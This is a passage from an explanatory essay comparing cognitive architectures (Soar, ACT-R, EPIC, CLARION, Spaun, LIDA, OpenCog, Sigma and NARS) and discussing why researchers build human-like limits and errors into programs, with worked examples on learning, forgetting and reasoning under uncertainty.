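How useful the new rules are depends on how general they are. The rules that Soar 9.4 learned mostly contained the exact values it had encountered. One subtraction rule applied only when the top number had the digits 5, 0 and 0 in neighbouring columns and the digit to subtract was 7. An arithmetic agent learned 1,263 such rules. In Soar 9.6, which keeps track of why each rule matched, the same agent learns 8, and the equivalent rule covers any column that has to borrow across a zero.

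Chunking creates no rule from a substate in which Soar made a choice at random or on the basis of learned numbers, because the same reasoning could turn out differently next time. Some of the rules it does create are too general, for example when the reasoning depended on something being absent from the substate. Chunking is off by default, and other researchers told Kennedy and De Jong that many of them leave it off because it makes an agent's behaviour hard to understand.

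Soar can turn a substate of any length into one rule and use it immediately, whereas ACT-R merges only two rules at a time and adopts the result gradually. According to Laird, Soar learns too fast for a model of people. Researchers who tried to match human learning closely in Soar had to change the architecture so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

In *Long-Term Symbolic Learning in Soar and ACT-R*, Kennedy and Trafton gave both systems 30 blocks problems, each solvable in one move, repeatedly and in random order. Soar learned eight rules and had finished learning by problem 15, while ACT-R learned 34 to 37 rules and took until problem 1,751. This was mainly because Soar's rules applied to any blocks in the right arrangement, while ACT-R's applied only to particular named blocks, so ACT-R needed roughly one rule per problem. ACT-R went through three stages that psychologists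 have described in people, first trying legal moves, then recalling earlier solutions, and finally just acting. Soar's way of learning to move blocks is clearly more effective, but Kennedy and Trafton had no human data on these problems, so we can't tell from the experiment which system learns at a more human pace.

### When learning slows an agent down

Learning new rules can make a program slower overall, because it has to check whether each rule applies. This is known as the utility problem. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured it on eight tasks in Soar. Chunking cut the number of actions on every task, by a factor of 5 to 14. On a set of logic problems, ten new rules made matching about ten times faster in total. On a magic-square puzzle, five new rules cut the number of actions by a factor of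 6.6, but each action took 25 times as long, so the task took about four times as long overall.

A single rule can take this much computation if it might match in many ways. One of their examples is a rule that looks for a two-step path from the current position to another point. To check it, Soar has to follow every connection from the current position and then every connection from each of those points. If every point has ten connections, there are 100 combinations to check, and a rule about five-step paths would have 100,000. The agent can't use its knowledge to shorten this search because matching is part of the fixed architecture.

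Tambe and colleagues found such rules in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had tried in Soar. They proposed restricting the language in which programmers write rules, so that the computation needed to match a rule grows only in proportion to the rule's length. This restriction makes some tasks more awkward to express.

A very large number of rules can also be a problem. In the 1990s Robert Doorenbos ran Soar until it had learned over 100,000 rules in each of several domains, and made matching about a hundred times faster. But Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, pointed out that faster matching doesn't remove the problem, because extra rules also give the agent more options to consider. They ran Soar on long series of problems and found that, in three domains, only 46% to 58% of the learned rules ever fired again.

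Kennedy and De Jong had Soar delete any learned rule that went unused for 5,000 decision cycles in a simulated tank battle. Over ten runs of 10,000 tank actions, the agent took significantly less total time than when it kept every rule. Newell had wanted Soar to retain all its knowledge, and Kennedy and De Jong concluded that this premise should be reconsidered. Soar can now delete learned rules that it rarely uses, and Laird reports that on current evidence the benefits of chunking far outweigh its drawbacks.

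ACT-R has the utility problem too, despite its human-like forgetting. In Kennedy and Trafton's experiment, the simulated person kept getting faster while the computer running the simulation got slower. Every run froze, the earliest after 340 problems and the latest after more than 32,000. Kennedy and Trafton couldn't tell whether the fault was in the software or in the theory. Since ACT-R keeps even the facts it can no longer recall, forgetting doesn't reduce the computer's work.

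### Learning from reward, facts and experiences

Chunking was Soar's only learning mechanism for many years, because its developers wanted as few mechanisms as possible. They have since given up that goal and added several more learning mechanisms.

Reinforcement learning adjusts Soar's numeric preferences, each of which estimates the reward that will follow from an operator in a given situation. After applying an operator, Soar moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the reward it expects from its next choice. Soar uses these numeric preferences only if its other preferences leave the decision open. A robot can therefore start with a rule against collisions and use trial and error only to learn whether to approach an object quickly or slowly.

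Semantic memory holds facts, such as a map of a building or the meanings of words. Soar's formulas for activating these facts come from ACT-R, where they explain human forgetting. In an agent, they are a good way to guess which fact it needs. The word "bank" should bring up a financial institution if the agent has just been dealing with one, and the edge of a river if it is in a canoe. Soar doesn't add facts to this memory automatically, so the agent has to store them deliberately.

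Episodic memory is a record of the agent's experiences. At the end of every decision, Soar automatically saves a snapshot of the top-level state, which gives it a more complete record than any person has. A robot can use these snapshots to remember where it last saw an object, or replay a sequence of events to find out what went wrong. Soar saves space by storing only what changed from one snapshot to the next, but the record keeps growing, and retrieving old episodes gradually takes more computation.

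### Soar and ACT-R compared

| Feature | ACT-R | Soar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers with one chunk each | No limit on size |
| One step of thought | One rule | One operator, put together from many rules |
| Choosing between options | Learned utility, with noise | Preferences first, then learned numbers |
| Not knowing what to do | The modeller's rules have to deal with it | An impasse and an automatic substate |
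| New rules | Merges two rules, needs repetition | Summarises a substate, usable at once |
| Facts and experiences | One declarative memory | Separate semantic and episodic memories |

The first two rows matter most for human limits. In *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar* (2007), Jones, Lebiere and Crossman programmed the same small pieces of behaviour in both systems. Some of Soar's current memories were added later, but the contrast in working memory still holds.

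One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. At one point the model needs to know which peg is free. In ACT-R, one rule requests this fact from declarative memory and a second rule uses it when it arrives. In Soar, a single rule can read it from working memory. Jones and colleagues think ACT-R is too strict here, since anyone with a little practice at the puzzle should simply know which peg is the third one.

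Another example favours ACT-R. Suppose a model has to deal with all of its unread messages. One Soar rule can match and handle every message at once, which people surely can't do. ACT-R has to retrieve the messages one by one, and has trouble even with that, because retrieving a message raises its activation, which makes the model likely to retrieve the same one again.

Jones and colleagues conclude that both architectures are extreme and that people are probably somewhere in between. They also found Soar models with hundreds of items available at once, mostly in applied systems. Programmers do have one reason to keep Soar's working memory small, because matching rules takes more computation as it grows. That reason has no particular connection to how much a person can keep in mind.

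Laird says that Soar's unlimited working memory can make complex agents easier to build, but makes models less likely to show the effects of people's limited short-term memory. Some researchers who use Soar to model people add their own limits to their models. This can work well, but because those limits belong to the individual model, a good match to human data provides little evidence about Soar.

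Soar also has a serial bottleneck, since it can select only one operator at a time. Jones and colleagues show that this sometimes makes it slower than ACT-R. An ACT-R rule can make three changes at once. A Soar operator that tries to do the same may cancel itself, because the first change can remove the conditions that justified selecting it. Programmers therefore tend to split the work across several operators. A Soar rule also can't count the items it matches, so a Soar model has to count them one at a time, as an ACT-R model does.

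Laird suggests that a future design could combine Soar's operators with a limited working memory, perhaps adding a buffer to describe an impasse. He doesn't know whether such a system could still do Soar's complex reasoning, or whether it would match how people think. If it couldn't do the reasoning, that would suggest that people have either more room in working memory than ACT-R allows or some other way around the limit.

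### What people have built with it

The largest Soar systems are simulated pilots. TacAir-Soar, from the 1990s, has more than 8,000 rules and flew all the US tactical missions for jets and propeller planes in large training simulations. A related program flew helicopters. The simulated pilots could complete missions on their own, change plans and chain of command mid-mission, and communicate in standard military language. TacAir-Soar's ability came from rules that people had written. It ran for hours at a time but, as Kennedy and Trafton note, without learning.

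Rosie, which began in 2011, learns by instruction. A person teaches it a new task in a restricted form of ordinary English, usually in one session, and Rosie generalises from that. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, solitaire games, Sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. For each one it learns the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and the meaning of any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie has also controlled mobile robots and a robot arm. In simulation it has learned to patrol a building, clean rooms and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

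These systems are good evidence that Soar works as a foundation for agents. It is harder to say how much of their success is due to the architecture, because TacAir-Soar depended on thousands of handwritten rules and Rosie starts out with considerable knowledge about language and about how to learn from a teacher. Very few of the results show whether Soar thinks like a person, and most of these projects were not designed to test that.

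### Laird's marks for Soar

In the 2022 overview, Laird assessed Soar against a list of abilities he considers important for human-like agents. He took the first nine from a list Newell published in 1990, leaving out abilities that apply mainly to biological systems, and added others.

| Mark | Abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Yes (8) | Flexible behaviour; pursuing goals; acting in real time; handling rich environments; using symbols; reasoning with images and space; using many kinds of knowledge; reasoning about past and future |
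| Partial (5) | Language; learning from experience; acting autonomously in a social community; reasoning about its own reasoning; emotion |
| No (2) | A sense of self; core and commonsense knowledge |

Laird counts 16 items, but the numbering skips from 7 to 9, so there are only 15. None of them is about whether Soar makes human mistakes.

Laird graded Soar himself, and he is fairly tough. Newell gave it a "yes" for learning in 1990, when it could do much less, but Laird lowers this to "partial" because agents don't learn new tasks from scratch. He also says that a harsher judge might give "partial" to many of the items he marked "yes". He thinks researchers tend to treat an ability found in a few agents as proof that any agent would have it on any task, which does not follow.

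Laird's main worry is that Soar can't "bootstrap" itself, meaning that an agent can't start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. Soar agents do well on specific, well-defined tasks. Rosie can do more, but it needs close human guidance to get very far, and it can't form new abstract concepts on its own. After working on Soar for 40 years, Laird feels that essential elements are still missing. He is unsure whether Soar agents lack common sense because they are missing knowledge, because the architecture can't represent and learn it, or both.

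This is a serious problem for a project that aims at general intelligence. It would matter much less for a theory of how adults perform one laboratory task, because the modeller can supply the knowledge those adults already have.

More recent work has continued on several of these gaps. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2024 dissertation by Elizabeth Goeddel on planning a robot arm's motion with several objectives, and a 2025 dissertation by James Boggs on combining visual and symbolic reasoning. Papers from 2026 cover agents with conflicting constraints and ways to translate Soar models into a form that engineers can check mathematically. Laird and colleagues have also proposed adding emotion and reasoning about one's own reasoning to the Common Model of Cognition, which summarizes what the designers of ACT-R, Soar and the related system Sigma agree on. Others have connected Soar to language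 models. The list has no title about an agent that can bootstrap itself.

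## Other designs and the goals behind them

The developers of ACT-R and Soar disagree mainly about how closely to copy people. Other researchers have started from different goals, such as simulating a brain, explaining consciousness, or reaching general intelligence by any method that works. The goal largely determines where a design's limits come from and whether researchers care if those limits differ from human ones.

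### Two other theories of people

David Kieras and David Meyer built EPIC (Executive-Process/Interactive Control) at the University of Michigan in the 1990s. They wanted to predict how people perform tasks that keep the eyes and hands busy, such as operating a radar display. Like ACT-R, EPIC has production rules and a 50-millisecond cycle, but all matching rules fire in the same cycle. A model can decide what to do about a tone and what to do about a light at the same moment, so EPIC has no serial cognitive bottleneck.

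EPIC's limits come from its simulated body. The eye sees fine detail, such as text, only near the point it is looking at, and has to move to read anything else. EPIC prepares hand movements one at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds for each feature, such as which hand or which finger to use. If the next keypress uses the same hand, EPIC doesn't have to prepare that feature again, so the press comes sooner.

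Kieras and Meyer explain much of the rest by strategy. When people must respond separately to two signals that arrive close together, their second response is slow. Many psychologists attribute this delay to a bottleneck in the mind, but Kieras and Meyer pointed out that experimenters usually tell people to respond to the first signal first. An EPIC model therefore has rules for each task, plus executive rules that hold back the second response until the first is done.

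Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone finishes the first response 600 milliseconds after the first signal. The second task takes 300 milliseconds for recognising the signal and deciding, and 100 for moving. If the second signal comes 500 milliseconds after the first, the second response doesn't have to wait and takes 400 milliseconds. If it comes only 100 milliseconds after the first, the model has decided by 400 milliseconds but doesn't start moving until 600. It finishes at 700, so the second response takes 600 milliseconds.

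If EPIC is right, people could avoid much of the delay in doing two tasks at once, given different instructions and enough practice. ACT-R's developers dispute this, citing the same kind of dual-task data. A weakness of EPIC's approach is that the modeller supplies the strategy as part of the model's knowledge, so a good fit to human data may come more from a well-chosen strategy than from the architecture itself.

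Ron Sun designed CLARION to account for people's ability to do things they can't explain. Most cyclists, for example, can't state the rules for staying upright. CLARION has an implicit level made of neural networks and an explicit level made of rules, and both contribute to each decision.

One task Sun and colleagues used was a computer game in which the player steers a vessel through a minefield using only instrument readings. CLARION's implicit network gives each possible move a value based on how similar moves have turned out. Any explicit rules that apply also recommend moves, and CLARION combines these recommendations with the network's values. It then adjusts the network slightly based on the outcome. If the move worked and no rule covers it, CLARION also creates a rule with the current readings as its conditions. It loosens those conditions if the rule keeps working and tightens them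 if the rule fails.

A CLARION model can therefore become skilled before it has any explicit rules. ACT-R's model of a radar operator learned in the opposite direction, starting with instructions and turning them into skill. People surely do both, and CLARION also allows learning from rules down to skill. CLARION's human limits come from its two levels. The networks need many repetitions to learn, and a modeller can simulate a distracted person by reducing the explicit level's contribution.

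### Simulating a brain

By 2012 researchers had simulated as many as 100 billion neurons, but none of the large simulations had shown how neurons produce a range of observable behaviour. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) presented Spaun, a much smaller model that performs eight tasks with 2.5 million simulated neurons. It can copy a handwritten digit, recognise one, learn which of three options gives the most reward, repeat a list, count, answer questions about a list, complete a pattern from examples, and solve problems like those in a standard test of reasoning. Its only input is a series of images, each shown for 150 milliseconds, and its only output is what it draws with a simulated arm. An "A" followed by a number specifies the task.

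The list task shows how it works. A pattern of firing across a group of neurons represents a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each concept or position has its own vector. When Spaun sees a 2 at the start of a list, it converts the image into the vector for "two" and binds that to the vector for "first position". Binding is an operation that combines two vectors into a third of the same length. If the next digit is a 6, Spaun binds "six" to "second position" and adds the result to what it already has:

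memory = TWO ⊗ P₁ + SIX ⊗ P₂

When a question mark appears, Spaun reverses the binding for the first position. This gives a vector close to "two", with some noise from the other pair. Spaun matches this vector to a stored concept, draws a 2 and moves on to the second position.

Spaun stores a list in a memory vector of fixed length, so each extra item adds noise and makes recall less accurate. Like people, it does best on the first and last items. For each list length, Eliasmith and colleagues generated 40 copies of Spaun with randomly varied neurons, as if they were testing 40 people. Of 22 average scores from a human experiment, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. The timing of Spaun's responses depends on four parameters, which they took from measurements of neurotransmitters and did not fit to the behaviour. This makes its match with human behaviour better evidence than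 a similar match from a model with a retrieval threshold estimated for the task.

Spaun's other scores are also close to human ones. It recognises 94% of handwritten digits it hasn't seen before, against about 98% for people, and gets 88% on the reasoning problems after an adjustment for guessing, against 89%. The 89% covers only 5 of the test's 36 problems, those that involve a single kind of rule. Spaun can't learn a completely new task or move its eyes, and its knowledge covers little except the digits from 0 to 9. It is an impressive account of how neurons could do several different things with the same circuits, but it isn't much of a step towards a general-purpose agent.

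### One thing in mind at a time

LIDA is an attempt to build a theory of consciousness into a working system. Its predecessor, IDA, was a program that Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis wrote to find new postings for US Navy sailors. LIDA adds learning, the L in its name.

The theory is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our being aware of them, and that something becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and the brain broadcasts it to all of the other processes. LIDA does this in a repeating cycle:

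1. It perceives its surroundings and recalls related memories, building up a picture of the current situation.
2. Small programs called attention codelets each look for one kind of thing that matters, and form coalitions around what they find.
3. The coalition with the most activation wins, and LIDA broadcasts its contents to the whole system.
4. The memories learn from the broadcast, and LIDA selects an action that fits it.

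If a driver is thinking about dinner when a child runs into the road, the coalition about the child should win the next competition. Everything the driver knows about braking then becomes available at once. Tamas Madl, Baars and Franklin estimated in 2011 that one cycle takes 260 to 390 milliseconds in people, several times as long as a cycle in ACT-R.

The main limit in LIDA is that only one coalition can win at a time. Franklin's group has used this to model the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets if it comes a fraction of a second after the first. LIDA's developers would have a reason to keep the limit even if they weren't trying to model people, because a broadcast of everything would give the rest of the system no guidance about what to deal with first. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count LIDA among the few architectures that explicitly aim at general intelligence.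 Matching human reaction times wouldn't show whether a system with such a broadcast has any experiences.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog's developers, led by Ben Goertzel, have little reason to reproduce human limits. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) gives their aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI) "at the human level and beyond". OpenCog is designed to let many methods, such as logical reasoning and neural networks, work on one shared store of knowledge, so that one can help when another cannot make progress.

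OpenCog stores knowledge in the Atomspace, a type of network called a metagraph, in which links can connect other links as well as nodes. To record that Ann believes birds fly, the system links "birds" to "fly" and then links Ann to that link. In the original system, now called OpenCog Classic, a pattern matcher searched this network and could also transform parts of it. Its successor, Hyperon, replaces the pattern matcher with a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program can contain a pattern with a gap, such as "Ann believes ___". When the program runs, it finds whatever fits the gap and replaces the pattern with the result.

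According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), MeTTa is unusual because its programs are themselves pieces of the metagraph. A program can therefore find, run and rewrite other programs the same way it looks up a fact about Ann. This could help a system improve its own methods, and it goes beyond human abilities, since people can't inspect or edit their own procedural memory.

OpenCog forgets items to free up memory, not to match a human forgetting curve. In the original system, items gain importance when they prove useful, and the system discards the least important ones when memory runs short.

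In 2021, part of the OpenCog community was building Hyperon while OpenCog Classic remained in practical use. In 2023, Hyperon's developers were presenting it as infrastructure for AGI. Infrastructure is hard to grade the way Laird graded Soar, and the argument for Hyperon depends mostly on its design.

### Sigma: one method for everything

Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's three founders, later developed Sigma at the University of Southern California. He returned to Soar's original goal of using very few mechanisms, but pursued it at a lower level by looking for a single mathematical method that could produce different kinds of memory and reasoning.

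The method he chose works on factor graphs, which break a complicated function into a network of simpler ones. *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (2021), which argues for using Sigma to run simulated characters, explains that programmers write knowledge in a high-level language, which Sigma compiles into these graphs. A general algorithm then solves the graphs, in effect by multiplying the simple functions together and summing over the variables the question doesn't involve.

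In this toy example, a robot uses the same arithmetic for memory, perception and an if-then rule. The robot sees something that is either a cup or a bowl. According to its memory, 70% of the objects in this room are cups and 30% are bowls. Its camera detects a wide shape, which it detects for 20% of cups and 90% of bowls. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a cup and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a bowl. The robot also has a rule that it should lift bowls with two hands and cups with one. The rule is written as a function that equals 1 for allowed combinations of object and number of hands, and 0 for the others. Multiplying by this function and adding up over the two objects gives 0.27 for two hands and 0.14 for one, so the robot uses two hands.

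Solving the graph is one step in a cognitive cycle that also includes input, decisions, learning and output. *Toward an Idiomatic Framework for Cognitive Robotics* (2021) compares the design to an hourglass, with many abilities at the top and a small common core at the waist. It adds that Sigma's commitments may suit an architecture aimed at human-like intelligence, but would hinder new ideas and technologies in a more general framework for robots.

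Learning has been a problem for Sigma. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, recalls that chunking came out of work on the power law of practice, a regularity in how people speed up with repetition. He has struggled for years to give Sigma its own chunking mechanism, hoping that one would follow from the architecture, but none quite has. The gap is notable because Sigma is supposed to get everything from one method, and particularly because Rosenbloom helped invent chunking.

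Rosenbloom retired in 2022 and now works largely on how to make sense of whole disciplines. In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), he looks for the core of disputed concepts, meaning what is necessary under all the competing definitions. For intelligence, he tentatively proposes adaptivity as the core.

### NARS: intelligence without enough of anything

Since the 1990s, Pei Wang of Temple University has defined intelligence as adaptation under a particular condition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) calls it "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The condition has three parts. The system is finite, so it must manage its memory and computing time. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value if they come late. It is also open to any task or information, including information that contradicts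 its existing beliefs.

For Wang, this condition distinguishes intelligence from ordinary computing. A program that sorts lists has a method that always works and never changes, so by his definition it has no intelligence, however useful it is. The definition is also stricter than bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea of sensible choice under limited time, knowledge and computing power. A system that accepts only the tasks it can handle could be boundedly rational, but it would not meet Wang's definition.

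Wang's own system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It has no axioms because any of its beliefs may turn out to be wrong. Each belief has a truth value made up of two numbers, which Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, sets out. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and confidence depends on how much evidence there is:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the total evidence, w⁺ is the supporting part, and k is a constant, usually 1. With k = 1, one success in two cases and 50 in 100 both have a frequency of 0.5, but the first has a confidence of 0.67 and the second 0.99. Confidence rises with the amount of evidence but never reaches 1.

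Suppose that the evidence for "birds fly" amounts to ten birds, nine of which flew. The belief has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. NARS also believes that Tweety is a bird, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Its deduction rule is

f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

so it concludes that Tweety flies, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.74. The conclusion is less certain than either premise. If NARS reasons one step further, from "things that fly can leave the garden" with both numbers at 0.9, the frequency falls to 0.81 and the confidence to 0.54. Long chains of reasoning become unreliable automatically.

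Now a good source reports that Tweety doesn't fly, with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.9. NARS can combine this with its own conclusion if the two come from separate evidence. Turning the confidence values back into amounts of evidence, its conclusion is worth about 2.8 cases, 2.5 of them positive, and the report is worth 9 negative ones. Adding these gives a frequency of 0.21 and a confidence of 0.92. NARS now thinks that Tweety probably doesn't fly, and it is more confident than before because it has more evidence. (The cases are really just a unit of measurement. NARS normally gets its two numbers from its input or from other beliefs and doesn't count anything.)

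NARS usually has more tasks than it can finish, so it divides its time among them according to priorities it learns from experience. It can therefore answer the same question differently at different times. Wang says that attention, forgetting and similar phenomena come from this way of allocating resources and don't have to be simulated separately. ACT-R, by contrast, has a specific equation for forgetting.

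Wang thinks that a definition of intelligence has to apply to people but can't depend on features that only people have, much as flying and flying like a bird are different engineering goals. He therefore treats human-specific errors as incidental. He still expects intelligent machines to resemble people in some ways. Kilic and Wang, in *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, argue that NARS has many human-like properties because the human mind also evolved to work with insufficient knowledge and resources.

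One example is Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people have to say which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logical answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. In NARS, positive evidence counts as well as negative, so turning over the 4 makes sense because it might reveal a vowel. But the 7 could reveal a counterexample, which is also evidence, so this definition of evidence doesn't by itself explain why so many people leave it.

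Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, consider adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that we don't normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or not, and that people rarely call it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best.

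I think Wang's definition better describes how people use the word "intelligence", but it has an awkward consequence. Wang takes adaptation to mean trying to use past experience, so a system that adapts and does worse as a result still counts as intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of his definition but suggests giving task success a somewhat larger role, as we do with animals and human experts.

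NARS is still under active development. Wang published a second edition of the book on its logic in 2025, and Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025) had talks on self-control, on tuning the system's settings by simulated evolution, and on combining it with language models. The Temple group has worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on an assistant that warns emergency drivers, and with Cisco on detecting unusual events in cities. But Temple University's *Scope and Boundary* lists much work still to do, including language, mathematics, perception and movement, and self-control, as well as testing and educating the system.

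Even basic parts of the logic are unsettled. Xu shows that the usual way of telling NARS to avoid something can backfire. Suppose that pressing a button while a light is on leads to pain 70% of the time, but pressing it in general leads to no pain 90% of the time. Programmers have usually expressed "avoid pain" as a goal of "no pain", which pressing the button seems likely to achieve. Since 0.9 is more than 0.7, NARS may press it even when the light is on. Nobody designed this mistake to be human-like, and a rat would probably not make it. Xu proposes representing things to avoid separately, as "anti-goals", and uses four small case studies to check that the new rules behave sensibly.

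*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) introduces a benchmark for translating reasoning problems from English into NARS's formal language. It includes only problems that a practical version of NARS already answers correctly in translated form. That makes it a reasonable test of translation, but a high score wouldn't show how well NARS reasons in general.

| Project | Goal | Source of limits |
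| --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | Predict human performance | Eyes, hands and strategy |
| CLARION | Explain skill and explicit knowledge | Slow implicit learning; distraction at the explicit level |
| Spaun | Connect brain activity to behaviour | Noise and timing of simulated neurons |
| LIDA | Model attention and consciousness | One broadcast at a time |
| OpenCog and Hyperon | General intelligence, human-level and beyond | Available memory and computing power |
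| Sigma | Human-like intelligence from one method | Work needed to solve the graph in each cycle |
| NARS | General intelligence | Insufficient knowledge and resources, by definition |

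## Why reproduce human limits and errors at all

Every program has finite memory and time, but copying human limits is a further step that usually makes a program slower and less accurate. Researchers have given five reasons for doing it. Human-like errors can be evidence about the mind, limits can be part of a good design, and some tools have to predict what people will do. Advanced AI might also need a model of human limits to work out what people want, or might be safer if it shared those limits.

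One reason to build human errors into a program is to help it pass for a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing imagined someone asking a hidden machine to add 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person who forgot to carry into the hundreds column would get the machine's answer. Turing explained that the machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

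An ACT-R model could give the same wrong answer because the carry fell below the retrieval threshold before the model needed it. The same mechanism should make the model lose more carries when it is interrupted, lose fewer with practice, and take longer on sums where it nearly forgets. Turing's machine would show these effects only if its programmer thought of each one separately. The distinction between errors that follow from a mechanism and errors that are programmed in isn't always sharp, since ACT-R's slips also depend on random noise and on similarities that the modeller chooses. But most arguments for reproducing human limits apply to only one of the two kinds.

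### Errors as evidence

A right answer reveals very little about how a program reached it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin from the problem that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Three programs might all add 6 and 3 and get 9, one by counting up from 6, another by looking up a stored fact, and a third by using binary arithmetic.

Programs that add by counting, by looking up facts and by binary arithmetic would differ in their timings and mistakes. The counting program takes longer over 6 + 3 than over 6 + 1, and its wrong answers are usually out by one. The lookup program takes about the same time over all pairs it has practised equally, and its wrong answers tend to be right answers to similar problems. The binary program is equally fast on all of these sums and makes no mistakes. To find out which program people run, researchers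 therefore have to look at when people are slow and what mistakes they make. Errors are useful evidence only if the program's mechanism produces them. The machine in Turing's imitation game drops a carry because Turing knew that people do, so its mistake doesn't help explain why people make it.

Response times can also fit more than one mechanism. In Sternberg's memory experiment, people slow down steadily as the list grows. This could happen if they check the letters one at a time, or if they check them all at once and divide a fixed capacity among them. Lieder and Griffiths cite several studies in which parallel processing with limited resources looks serial. They also think that recent work on multitasking favours the view behind EPIC, in which tasks interfere because they compete for the same local resources, over ACT-R's single central bottleneck. They add that even within one architecture,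 most phenomena have many possible explanations.

The usual reply, from Newell, is that researchers could tell the theories apart by testing them on a large and varied set of tasks. I find this convincing as a method, but it depends on modellers keeping the same parameter values from task to task, which they often don't do. This reason for reproducing human limits and errors also applies only to people who want to explain the mind.

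### Forgetting that fits the world

Another defence, which goes back to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, is that some limits are useful. Simon thought that a good way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the mind that uses it. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second lies between $5.50 and $9.75, they can take it without looking at the other five.

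John Anderson's rational analysis turned this way of thinking into a procedure. The researcher specifies the goal of some mental process, builds a model of the environment it works in, and assumes as little as possible about the mind's computing limits. The researcher then works out the best possible behaviour and compares it with what people do. If the prediction is wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

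Memory looks like a poor candidate for this treatment, as most people think theirs is bad. Anderson and Lael Schooler replied that any system with a huge store of memories has to fail sometimes, because searching all of it costs too much. The best it can do is to check memories in order of how likely it is to need them and stop when the next one isn't worth the trouble. If p is the probability that a memory is the one needed, G the gain from finding it and C the cost of checking it, the search should stop when

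pG < C

If finding the right fact is worth 100 times the effort of checking one memory, then memories with less than a 1% chance of being needed aren't worth checking. To an observer, skipping them looks like forgetting.

If memory is well designed, the things we are more likely to need should be easier to recall. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, estimated the odds of needing something from three records of everyday demands on memory. These were two years of *New York Times* headlines, in which each word prompts the reader to recall what it refers to; a collection of what adults said to young children; and Anderson's email from March 1985 to December 1989, in which each message was a reason to recall something about its sender. For the headlines and email, they estimated how likely a word or sender was to appear on a given day from its appearances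 over the previous 100 days. For the speech to children, they used the previous 100 utterances to estimate how likely a word was to appear in the next one.

How often something had appeared recently was a simple guide to whether it would appear next. A word that had been in the headlines on 30 of the last 100 days had a 30% chance of being there the next day. Someone who had sent email on 30 of the last 100 days had about a 27% chance of sending one the next day, and a word in 30 of the last 100 utterances to a child had about a 23% chance of being in the next utterance.

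In Anderson and Schooler's fitted line for the headlines, a word that last appeared one day ago has about a 12% chance of appearing again. The chance is 2.6% after 10 days and 0.5% after 100 days, so each tenfold increase in the gap divides the odds by a little over five. The odds fall as a power of the time since the last use, with an exponent of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. An exponential curve, like that of radioactive decay, doesn't fit any of the three records or the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus measured on himself in the 1880s at delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. A power function fits his curve very well.

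The spacing effect also appears in the headline records. Among words that had been in the headlines exactly twice in 100 days, those whose appearances were close together were more likely to return if the second appearance was recent. If it was long ago, words whose appearances were far apart were more likely to return. Human recall follows the same pattern. This may be because a cluster of old headlines usually means a story has ended, while widely spaced headlines suggest a subject that keeps coming back. The standard ACT-R equation gets this effect wrong, so here the headlines matched human memory better than the model did.

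The curves match in shape but not in rate, since Ebbinghaus's exponent was only 0.126. Anderson and Schooler's theory allows for this because it predicts only that both curves are power functions, not that they are equally steep, but this makes the test less demanding. They believe that memory has its form because the environment has the same one, but accept that the match could be a coincidence. I worry more that some of the pattern in the environment may be an effect of human memory, because people tend to mention what they can easily remember when they write headlines, talk to children and send emails.

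Researchers have since made the stronger claim that forgetting improves a person's judgement as well as saving effort. Schooler and Ralph Hertwig argued this in 2005 using the recognition heuristic. If you have to say which of two cities is larger and have heard of only one, you pick that one. The heuristic works because people hear about large cities more often, and it requires some ignorance because it can't help you choose between two cities you know.

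Here is an example with made-up numbers. Take 100 cities, and suppose that the recognition heuristic is right 80% of the time, that further knowledge gives the right answer for 60% of pairs in which you know both cities, and that otherwise you guess. If you remember all 100 cities, you get 60% right. If you have forgotten half of them, you recognise exactly one city in about 50.5% of pairs, both in 24.7% and neither in 24.7%. Your score is

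0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.6 + 0.247 × 0.5 = 0.68

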